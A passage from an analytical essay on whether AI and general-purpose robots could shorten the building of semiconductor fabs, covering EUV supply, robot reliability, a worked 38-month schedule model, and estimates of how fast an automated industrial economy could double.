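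SMIC's workaround also relied on foreign equipment. Chinese customers bought an estimated 70 percent of ASML's advanced DUV machines in 2024, as they stocked up before export rules tightened further. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips. If China took as long as ASML did to get from a prototype to a machine for high-volume production, it would have one in about 2033, though its engineers know that the technology works and can study ASML's solutions.

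China's experience suggests that money alone isn't enough to develop this kind of manufacturing quickly, and that engineers take much of the knowledge with them when they change jobs, since the team recruited people who had worked at ASML. But China's task is harder than expansion would be for ASML, which already has a working design and willing suppliers. China has to develop its own mirrors, lasers and stages at the same time, often without help from the companies that now make them.

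ASML plans to increase its annual output of standard EUV machines from 44 in 2025 to 110 in 2028, which would mean doubling it about every two years and three months. Better planning, advance payments and AI-assisted training could plausibly speed this up. Reaching several hundred machines a year by 2028 would be much harder, because Zeiss would need many more polishing and measuring instruments, and people able to use them, well before ASML could begin final assembly. In October, ASML said it was looking for ways to exceed its 2028 plan but gave no new target.

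## General-purpose robots for the remaining manual work

Even with better schedules and faster toolmakers, people would still have to pull cables, join pipes and fit seals, because purpose-built machines work best on jobs that repeat. A general-purpose robot might learn many of these jobs without a new design for each. Some are humanoids, with two arms and usually two legs, while others have arms on a wheeled base or a table. In 2026 a few worked for days on one simple task. These robots still often fail when the object or the room is new, and both change all the time on a building site.

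### From an instruction to a movement

Most of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, so it can already recognise a fridge or a cable. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the American company Physical Intelligence. If someone asks the robot to clean a kitchen, a planning model picks the next short step, such as opening the fridge door. An image generator can then draw what the cameras should show a few seconds later, perhaps with the gripper closed around the handle. A smaller network uses the instruction, the drawing and the current camera images to calculate the next 50 small movements. Those 50 movements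 cover one second on most of the robots, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new set, so it can correct its aim if the door moves.

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, also separates planning from motion. Its planner updates seven to nine times a second, while a faster network sends commands to 35 joints 200 times a second, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). A third network, added in January 2026, handles balance and walking. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*. Simulation is less useful for fitting a rubber seal, because the result depends on friction and small changes in shape that are hard to model.

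### Where the training data comes from

The most direct way to teach a robot is teleoperation, in which a person steers it through a task while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. The robotics company Figure used about 500 hours of these recordings to train the first version of its system. The method is slow because each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time.

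Video of people at work is cheaper to collect. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure decided to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. But a video doesn't record how hard the person pressed, and a robot's hand differs from a human one.

Robots can also learn from their own attempts. In *π*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence reports that practice on real robots more than doubled successes per hour on its harder laundry and espresso tasks and roughly halved failures.

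Ai and colleagues found a way to use bad recordings too. They labelled each recording with its speed, quality and mistakes, then prompted the trained robot to work fast and at the highest quality. In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, a model trained without these labels could get worse when sloppier recordings were added, while the model trained with them kept improving. A fab could therefore use recordings of botched repairs to help train its robots, as long as somebody labelled the mistakes.

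### Unfamiliar homes and objects

The π0.7 system often succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on tasks it was trained on. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a new robot, it succeeds 60 to 80 percent of the time. The researchers admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new, because their training recordings cover so many situations.

The hardest transfer test used two heavy industrial arms for which there were no recordings of laundry folding. The system folded shirts in 80 percent of attempts. Ten expert teleoperators, who had also folded shirts only with other robots, succeeded in 80.6 percent of their first attempts. The result is impressive for the software, but a person folding a shirt by hand would hardly ever fail.

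People can also coach the robot in words. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the robot was asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. It made a few false starts and did only part of the job, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then trained the planner on those spoken steps, and the robot could do the task without a coach. An experienced technician could perhaps teach a repair this way without learning to steer a robot.

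Figure tested a later version of its system in 30 homes where it had done no training. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, and they finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour did so in 9 percent.

As with process tools, a few successful runs can't show that a robot rarely fails. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports strong results on long tasks with unfamiliar objects, but they are based on only ten attempts per task.

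### Four minutes, ten hours and three days

In January 2026, Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher without help. It carried out 61 separate actions in four minutes, according to *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026). One successful demonstration doesn't show how often the robot fails.

Figure's parcel-sorting test in May gives a better idea of endurance. The robots took turns placing small parcels barcode down on a conveyor belt. After 64 hours they had sorted more than 80,000, or about one every 2.9 seconds, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*. Figure's chief executive says people take about three seconds per parcel.

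The company also held a ten-hour contest in which an intern beat a robot by 192 parcels, Imperatrice reports in *« C’est la dernière fois qu’un humain gagnera »* (2026). At three seconds a parcel, a contestant would handle about 12,000 parcels in ten hours, so the margin was less than 2 percent.

These robots had improved quickly. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) had found that Figure's robot was about four times slower than an average worker in an earlier one-hour demonstration. They estimated that most robots were three to ten times slower than people.

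But the parcel test was much easier than work in a fab. Figure ran it in its own building and sent the same parcels round in a loop. The robots sometimes dropped a bag or misjudged a grip, which mattered little. A stuck robot could reset itself, and another could take its place if it needed maintenance, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*. In a fab, a robot that gets stuck halfway through a repair may leave a tool open and out of use.

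Connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and the sockets are hard to see, is the test in Rivière and Denain's survey that most resembles hooking up a tool. They found no robot that had attempted the whole job, although one robot had inserted four kinds of rigid plug without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99 percent reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, where the sockets are easier to reach.

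### Humanoids in factories

Car plants have tried humanoid robots mainly on loading and sorting. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that BMW gave no human speed for comparison. The robot did the same job throughout the pilot, behind extra safety barriers.

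At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, humanoid robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, and succeed more than 98 percent of the time, according to company figures in City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. According to the article, humanoids aren't expected to do wiring or welding in car plants for at least another eight years.

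Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car maker, reported that a humanoid robot fitting fasteners succeeded 90.2 percent of the time in March 2026 and 98 percent in July. According to Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto*, Xiaomi showed robots sorting car parts for a full shift in November but published no error counts. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports that its robot's final success rates fell short of the researchers' expectations. They concluded that the robot might need a memory of what it had already done.

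Chip plants are only beginning to test humanoids. GlobalFoundries will test Atlas, a humanoid from Boston Dynamics, in early 2027, mainly to find out which jobs might suit it. The chipmaker already uses Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Two Spots in Singapore have made more than 90,000 inspections in the sub-fab since April and completed 99 percent of their missions, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). They can get around among the pumps and pipes, but repairing this equipment is much harder than inspecting it.

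STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, plans to put more than 100 humanoids into its older fabs over the next few years. It has shown one loading a wafer carrier into a machine, a job that ceiling vehicles do in newer fabs. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* points out that rebuilding the old plants would be expensive, so a robot that fits into a space designed for people may be cheaper.

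Building sites are further behind in adopting general-purpose robots. Rivière and Denain found mostly specialised machines there, and there seems to have been no public trial of a general-purpose robot on a fab construction site.

### Two hundred actions in a row

A success rate that sounds high for one action can be far too low for a whole job. Suppose replacing a worn ring in an etching tool takes 200 actions, such as loosening a bolt or wiping part of a wall. If a robot gets each action right 99.9 percent of the time, it will finish the job without an error about 82 percent of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). At 99.99 percent per action, that rises to about 98 percent.

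A robot can do better if it notices and corrects its mistakes. The table gives the share of 200-action jobs that end with no uncorrected error.

| Success per action | No errors corrected | Half corrected | 90 percent corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

Correcting nine out of ten errors therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many. It may also be easier, because a robot can compare a photograph with the drawing or measure how tight a bolt is. But robots still miss many of their own failures. In one set of tests in *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a new failure detector raised no false alarms but caught only about half of the failures. Even when a robot spots an error, it can't always fix a stripped thread or pick up a screw that has fallen behind a pump.

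The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. But a camera that has shifted slightly could spoil 20 actions in a row, and a second attempt would then fail for the same reason as the first.

The best robots may already be close to 99.9 percent reliable on a single familiar task. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking is more than 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent. PIABOT Robotics, a Chinese company, says its robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics plant, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Even if the claim is accurate, a robot that fails on average once in 760 tasks would have about a 5 percent chance of completing that many without an error. No robot has shown this reliability across 200 different actions inside a chipmaking tool.

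How much reliability a fab needs depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the robot succeeds in 99.9 percent of actions and corrects half of its errors, so almost 10 percent of jobs end with an uncorrected error. Leak tests and test wafers would reveal most of these errors before they did any harm, and the fab would lose some hours repeating the work. If one in 100 of these errors damaged the tool, at $1 million each time, the average cost would be about $950 a job, more than the $600 of technician time the robot saved in the earlier maintenance example. If the robot corrected 90 percent of its errors, the cost would fall to about $200. Technicians damage tools too, so the robot's accident rate should be compared with theirs, which fabs rarely publish.

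### Prices, output and hands

The cheapest humanoids already cost less than a car. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a price of about $13,500 for a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-sized Optimus. A complete system for a factory costs much more. A study cited by Centrum.cz puts it at 2.2 million to 4.9 million Czech crowns (very roughly $100,000 to $230,000) and projects about $60,000 by the end of the decade if parts become cheaper.

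Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. But a $150,000 system that takes two and a half times as long as a person, like the bearing maker's humanoids, would take about 17 months of non-stop work to do so, not counting the cost of maintenance, supervision or mistakes. According to Centrum.cz, nobody has yet shown publicly that a humanoid on a factory line has paid for itself.

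Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. UBTECH, a Chinese maker, opened a plant in September with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). If one robot could replace one worker, 25,000 would be enough to staff two or three very large fab sites, so for now the robots' skill is a bigger limit than their number.

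Hands are one of the main hardware problems. A dexterous hand needs many small motors to move its joints, and they have to survive constant use. One advanced hand cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and training. The π0.7 robots use simple two-fingered grippers, which are good enough for folding shirts and peeling vegetables. Fitting a hidden seal may require a sense of touch, and Figure has added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips and cameras to their palms.

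Batteries and cooling also limit how long a robot can work. If each robot spends one hour in five charging, keeping 100 posts filled takes 125 robots. In a clean room, a robot can't simply cool itself by blowing hot air past the wafers.

### Would AI that can do office work also run machines?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that capable robots would follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do the work people can do at a competitive cost. He thinks an AI system would need spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to keep learning to do every remote job, and that it could use the same skills to operate a robot.

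Binder also thinks suitable hardware exists. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they have used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a hook made of two rigid fingers. He reasons that if a competent person can do skilled work with such simple equipment, competent AI could too.

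Office work and machine control may not need the same skills. An AI system can spend an hour designing a bracket, but a robot pushing a seal into a groove has to respond to a change in force within a fraction of a second. A system too slow to control the robot directly could still write simulations, sort recordings and train a faster network to control it. AGI would therefore probably speed up robotics a great deal, though the new controllers would still need practice on real equipment.

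The shirt-folding test suggests how much that practice matters. The ten teleoperators had human intelligence and an average of 375 hours of experience with robots, yet they failed about one time in five when folding shirts with arms they had not used for that task before. They would surely have improved with practice. An AI system would have an advantage because its developer could copy what one robot learned to all the others.

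### Redesigning the job instead

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects AI to transform manufacturing without large numbers of humanoid robots. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, he compares 1,000 general-purpose robots with a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. Designing such a chain is expensive today, but he expects AI to do that work.

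Drexler's argument fits a valve factory or a wafer line, where the same motions repeat millions of times, better than it fits a building site. He says that assembling unique parts is hard to automate but matters little because it happens rarely. But building a fab consists largely of such work and takes tens of millions of hours.

Redesign could still reduce that work, but changes such as standard plugs and tools that swap their own worn parts would mainly help new plants. STMicroelectronics, which has old buildings that it can't easily redesign, has chosen humanoid robots.

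The Samsung engineer who expects fabs to keep needing real test wafers doubts that even capable humanoids would add much. Fabs already automate the repeated motions, and a general-purpose robot has more ways to go wrong than a machine built for one task. A robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses. The engineer thinks it would take at least months of testing to show that robots were substantially more reliable than people, and argues that training more technicians is easier than building robots to replace them.

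The published success rates make the point about reliability convincing for repairs inside expensive tools. The argument about need applies to running a fab but not to building one, which requires thousands of electricians and pipefitters whose skills take years to learn. The engineer considers capable humanoids extremely unlikely within ten years of normal research. Progress in 2026 makes that look too pessimistic for simple factory work, though not yet for work inside a chipmaking tool.

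### Steering robots from a distance

Teleoperation could make robots useful before they can work on their own. A pipefitter in Ohio could steer a robot in Arizona in the morning and another in Texas in the afternoon. Technicians in Taiwan could cover the American night shift during their own day. This would ease local labour shortages and reduce the danger of working at height, but people elsewhere would still have to do the work.

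Operating a robot remotely also tends to be slower than working by hand, because the operator sees through cameras and feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Binder notes that companies have used remote operation only where a person couldn't be present. If it takes twice as long, a site with a shortage of pipefitters would need twice as many.

A robot saves labour if it does most of the work and a person helps only when it gets stuck. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot running Physical Intelligence's software worked on its own 92 percent of the time in a trial at a laundry business. If a person had to steer for the other 8 percent, one operator could in theory look after 12 robots.

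If ten robots each need help 8 percent of the time, two or more would need it at once about 19 percent of the time, and with only one operator, at least one robot would have to wait. A second operator would reduce that to about 4 percent of the time. Using two operators for ten robots still saves a lot of labor if each robot works as fast as a person. If each robot takes two and a half times as long, the ten robots do the work of four people, so the net saving is only two workers.

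## A worked schedule for one foundry

How much time AI and robots could save on a whole fab project depends on how much of its schedule is labour. This calculation starts from Exyte's estimate that an American fab takes 38 months from permitting and design to the first wafers.

Exyte's own breakdown has only two parts: construction, and permitting and design. Construction starts in month 14 and takes 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Permitting and design can continue until month 20, but the last six months overlap with construction and don't delay it.

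### Splitting the 38 months

In the table below, only the total and the break at month 14 come from Exyte. Every other number is an assumption. Labour-paced time would shrink if people or machines worked faster, whether in an office or on site. Fixed time depends on physics, suppliers or the law.

| Stage | Months | Labour-paced (assumed) | Fixed (assumed) | Main reasons for the fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
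| Consents | 8 (assumed) | 2 | 6 | Official reviews, notice periods |
| Design | 6 (assumed) | 4.8 | 1.2 | Ground tests, suppliers' data |
| Construction | 14 (assumed) | 10 | 4 | Concrete, weather, late equipment |
| Tool installation and qualification | 10 (assumed) | 6 | 4 | Pumping, leak tests, test wafers |
| Total | 38 (Exyte) | 22.8 | 15.2 | |

The ten months for tools have the most evidence behind them. UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that TSMC was moving tools into its second Arizona fab in October 2026 and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, about nine to 11 months later. Other fabs may need longer. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) cites a Nikkei report that qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to a year after the tools are in, and longer for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's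 *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel began installing tools there in October 2026 and expects the plant to operate before the end of 2028. Intel hasn't said which process the fab will run, so it may be in less of a hurry.

Nobody has measured the 60 percent share of labour-paced time, but TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that it isn't absurdly high. The first part of the site took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, partly because of labour problems, and TSMC plans to build later parts in about two, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. If TSMC does this with human crews, at least three of those five years weren't a fixed part of the schedule. Some of the three years may have been due to caution or inexperience, though, and faster workers wouldn't have saved that time.

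### The formula, with one case in full

The new duration is the fixed time plus the labour-paced time divided by the speed-up:

T = F + L ÷ s

Here F is 15.2 months, L is 22.8 months, and s is how many times faster the labour-paced work goes. If s is 5, that work takes 22.8 / 5 = 4.56 months, and the whole project takes 15.2 + 4.56, or about 19.8 months.

Crews in Taiwan already build this fast. Exyte's average there is 19 months, though that may be measured to an earlier end point, and Semiconductor Digest reports that one very large, American-owned fab took about 20 months. A fivefold speed-up in all the labour on an American project would therefore roughly match the current pace in Taiwan, which crews achieve partly by building around the clock.

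Speeding up labour further would save little time. A tenfold speed-up would cut the project to 17.5 months and a hundredfold one to 15.4. No speed-up of labour alone would bring it below 15.2 months.

That floor can be lowered, because "fixed" here means only that more labour wouldn't help. Taiwanese builders start construction in month 6, while the table has 7.2 months of fixed time in the first two stages. If an American state matched Taiwan's six months and the later stages stayed the same, the project would take 30 months without automation. With a fivefold speed-up after construction starts, it would take 17.2 months.

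### Three levels of automation

The speed-ups in the next table are assumptions too, and the last two rows describe machines that don't yet exist for most of this work.

| Who does the work | Speed-up (assumed) | Labour-paced months left | Total months | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | 2 | 11.4 | 26.6 | 11.4 |
| Supervised machines | 3 | 7.6 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| Machines working alone | 5 | 4.6 | 19.8 | 18.2 |

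No published result for a whole fab supports doubling the speed of human crews. On this schedule, crews would need to work only 1.1 times as fast to save the two months that McKinsey credits to AI scheduling. McKinsey's *Smarter growth, lower risk* reports that better management helped complete a multibillion-dollar fab 20 percent faster. If that means 20 percent less time, crews on this schedule would need to work 1.5 times as fast to match it. The tool-installation crews in Israel came closer to doubling their speed, taking about 45 percent less time than scheduled, but they did only one part of the job.

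Using a single speed-up for all the labour is also too crude, because AI can help office workers more than pipefitters. Consents and design take about 6.8 of the 22.8 labour-paced months. If that work went five times as fast and the rest twice as fast, the project would take 15.2 + 1.4 + 8 = 24.6 months, about a third less than today.

Supervised machines could come close to the assumed factor of 3 just by working at the pace of today's crews for two ten-hour shifts every day. That is 140 hours a week, or 2.8 times the usual 50. The total of 22.8 months is almost the same as the 23 months Exyte gives for Singapore and Malaysia.

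Machines working alone could run all 168 hours of the week, which gives a speed-up of 3.4. To reach 5, they would also have to do about one and a half times as much work per hour as a crew, which could mean quicker machines or more of them in the same space. Even slow machines would help if they were reliable enough. A robot that takes two and a half times as long as a person but never stops would still give a speed-up of 1.3, and a total of about 32 months.

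### Which assumption matters most

The labour-paced share needs testing because it is the weakest number in the calculation. The delivery date of the lithography tools also needs testing, because a finished building can't make advanced chips without them. Suppose the company orders the tools on the first day of the project and they arrive in month D. Installation and qualification then take another 4 + 6 ÷ s months. The project ends in month D + 4 + 6 ÷ s or at the date from the main formula, whichever is later.

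| Assumption changed | AI-directed labour | Supervised machines | Machines alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 22.8 | 19.8 |
| 40% of time is labour-paced | 30.4 | 27.9 | 25.8 |
| 80% of time is labour-paced | 22.8 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Lithography tools arrive in month 12 | 26.6 | 22.8 | 19.8 |
| They arrive in month 24 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 29.2 |
| They arrive in month 36 | 43.0 | 42.0 | 41.2 |

With machines working alone, raising the labour-paced share from 40 to 80 percent saves about 12 months. Delaying the lithography tools from month 12 to month 36 adds more than 21 months. By comparison, the schedules for AI-directed people and machines working alone differ by about seven months under the starting assumptions.

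In the fully automated case, the delivery date has no effect on the schedule unless it falls after about month 15. Each month of delay beyond that adds a month to the project. If the tools arrive in month 36, human crews working at today's speed would finish in month 46 and the machines in month 41, so full automation would save less than five months instead of 18. The calculation exaggerates this slightly, because crews would install the other tools while they waited.

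The assumption about the labour-paced share therefore matters more for a company that already has a place in ASML's queue, while the delivery assumption matters more for a newcomer ordering in December 2026, because delivery could easily come in month 24 or later. Even TSMC has trouble with deliveries. C.C. Wei told investors in April that the company was trying to bring in equipment sooner but that supply was still very tight (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

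### Terafab and Brazos County

Musk now hopes for a first test chip from Terafab in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). He acknowledged considerable uncertainty about these dates. If construction starts in December 2026, Exyte's 24 months would put the first wafers in December 2028, and the ramp to volume production would follow. The volume target is therefore ambitious, though a company that built at Taiwan's pace might come close.

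The test chip's date is much harder to explain, because it would come five or six months after construction started, while the formula gives about 11 months even for machines working alone (8 fixed months plus 16 ÷ 5). A small pilot line in an existing building could produce a chip that early, but that would be little evidence of how fast anyone can build a fab.

TSMC's plan for a new Texas site, in neighbouring Brazos County, is far slower. Construction would begin in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. The company hasn't committed to the site, and it may be spreading out the spending on purpose. Still, anyone who thinks 38 months is too optimistic for an American fab can put a larger total into the formula. If the same 60 percent share of a 60-month project went five times faster, the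 project would take 24 + 36 ÷ 5 = 31.2 months.

### Ramp, redesign and cost

The formula covers only the time until the first wafers. Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp, with "no shortcuts". Adding one to two years to both schedules gives 50 to 62 months today and about 32 to 44 with machines working alone. The saving is still 18 months, but it falls from 48 percent of the project to between 29 and 36 percent. AI might shorten the ramp as well. A fab's review board now takes nine to 12 months to approve a process change, and McKinsey estimates that AI could cut that time by up to 20 percent.

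The calculation also assumes that machines build the same plant people build now. Designers could use standard connections, or have a factory make the pipework while officials review the permits. Such changes are most valuable where they remove fixed time. Once labour is five times as fast, removing a month of today's labour from the critical path saves only six days, while removing a month of waiting saves the whole month. A builder with very good robots would have more reason to pay for faster-hardening concrete or a reserved place in a supplier's queue.

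The result also leaves out cost savings. If machines halved Exyte's construction hours, the builder of a $20 billion plant would save more than $1 billion in wages at the rate assumed earlier, before paying for the machines. That could make a project worthwhile even if it finished no sooner.

### More fabs or faster fabs

So far the calculation has covered one fab with all the workers it needs. A country that wants many fabs has to share its workers among them, and then the number of fabs it can finish follows a different formula:

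Fabs finished per year = available workers ÷ person-years of work per fab

This formula doesn't include how long each fab takes to build. Suppose a country has 35,000 people who can build fabs, and each fab requires 17,500 person-years of work, the middle of Exyte's range. The country can finish two fabs a year. If construction and tool installation take two years, four fabs are under way at any time, with an average of 8,750 workers each.

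Suppose companies want four new fabs a year, but there are only enough workers to build two. The sites that have already hired their crews can finish on schedule, while the other projects wait for workers or never begin. The labour shortage halves the number of new fabs without lengthening construction at the sites that have crews. In practice, contractors would also hire workers away from one another, so some sites would run late.

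Robots could relieve this shortage without making any single project faster. If they did half of the work at the same pace as people, each fab would need 8,750 person-years of human labour, and the same 35,000 people could finish four fabs a year. Faster construction alone would not relieve the shortage. If builders put twice as many people on each site and finished in one year instead of two, the country would still finish only two fabs a year.

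The number of workers per fab is uncertain, and it matters as much here as the labour-paced share did for a single project. A consultant's model for TSMC's Brazos County plan has an average of 9,841 construction workers a year from 2027 to 2029, with a peak of 18,134. If these jobs are full-time, the project would take about 29,500 person-years, and 35,000 workers could finish only 1.2 such projects a year.

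In the 2010s, China's lead over the United States was much larger in the number of fabs built than in the speed of building them. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* reports, using VerWey's figures, that the United States built 55 fabs in the 1990s, 43 in the 2000s and 22 in the 2010s, while China built 14, 75 and 95. China completed more than four times as many as the United States in that final decade, but its largest fabs took only about 30 percent less time than the American average. Demand, subsidies and the supply of workers probably explain much of the difference in numbers.

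TSMC expands mainly by building in parallel. It has nearly 20 projects under way worldwide, some of them packaging plants, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). If each project takes three years, TSMC finishes six or seven a year. Robots could help it run more construction sites at once, but each new leading-edge fab would still have to wait for lithography tools.

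## Whether an automated chain could expand itself

In the schedule for a single fab, the robots and process tools came from outside suppliers. If machines could do every job in the chain, including the work at ASML and its suppliers, the chain could make its own robots and tools. Robots would build fabs, the fabs would make chips, and the chips would run more robots. Some researchers think an automated economy could double in size about once a year. The Samsung engineer who expects fabs to keep needing test wafers thinks advanced chip capacity would still take more than four years to double.

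### The chip production feedback loop

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. It could write better AI software, design better chips, or make more chips with the help of robots. Forethought calls the last one the chip production feedback loop. In this loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the fabs and run them. The extra chips train and run better AI, which designs better robots to build more fabs.

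This loop has the longest delays because building a fab takes years. Training a new AI model takes about three months, and bringing new chip technology into existing fabs takes many months. The delay depends on how much of the chain the robots cover. Robots that assemble a fab from finished tools would produce results sooner than robots that first had to build the factories that make parts for EUV machines.

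Forethought still thinks this loop is the most likely to speed up over time. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, which keeps the doubling time constant, and any improvement in the robots then shortens it. Forethought gives chip production on its own about an 80 percent chance of speeding up, compared with about 50 percent for software, where improvements get harder to find. It calls these odds very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. They are also a poor guide to the starting speed. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes very fast only later.

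### Two estimates of the doubling time

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of physical production into three stages. In the first, which is the source of their tenfold claim, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace those workers and factories build more factories. A network of factories could together make everything it needs, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage, far more speculative than the other two, is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things and might double in days or weeks.

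For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could double with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control them. One of their methods compares the value of what factories produce with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much as they own. (The note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit of running day and night would outweigh the cost of replacing human labour. They also think AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

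Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, and building those in weeks would cost far more than building them over a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one to two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the office staff whose pay is part of a robot's price.

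*The Industrial Explosion* gives inconsistent estimates of the first doubling time. The estimate is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar payback calculation and adds that outside investors would buy robots. The number of robots could then grow faster than their earnings alone could fund, until factories couldn't build them any faster. Both calculations assume that robots match good workers, and today's humanoids are far from doing so in a fab.

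Growth could also speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take 18 months in all, and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so some limit would have to slow growth before then.

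### Input-output tables and von Neumann's growth rate

Damon Binder's calculation is more detailed because it follows what each industry buys. An input-output table lists how much of every product each industry uses to make its own products. The US government publishes one for the American economy, along with tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* gives a simple version of his model, in which industries can use only what the economy made in the previous period. The maximum growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which no product runs short.

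Suppose an economy has only two industries, machinery and materials, and each uses up its inputs over the course of a year.

| To make 100 units of | Machinery needed | Materials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 30 | 40 |
| Materials | 10 | 30 |

If the economy starts with 150 units of machinery and 300 of materials, it can make 300 units of machinery and 600 of materials. That takes 90 + 60 = 150 units of machinery and 120 + 180 = 300 units of materials, exactly what it has. Both stocks have doubled, so their ratio is unchanged and the economy can double again the next year. No other mix can sustain faster growth, so the maximum growth rate is 100 percent a year.

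Suppose instead that the economy starts with the same total in the wrong proportions, 300 units of machinery and 150 of materials. Materials are short, so the quickest solution is to make only materials for a year. The economy uses all its materials and 50 units of machinery to make 500 units of materials, and has 250 units of machinery left. From then on it can double every year, but its total after the first year is 750 units instead of 900. A real economy that makes too many consumer goods and too few machines would have a similar delay.

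### Binder's result for 402 industries

Binder applied this method to the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his longer technical series, uses the 398 that have a matching product category. Machines last for years, so he also included how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. He replaced human workers with robots and computing, but otherwise kept the production methods of 2017.

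The doubling times below follow from the growth rates in that series. Each row adds one more source of delay or cost to those in the rows above.

| What the calculation includes | At today's operating hours | With plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
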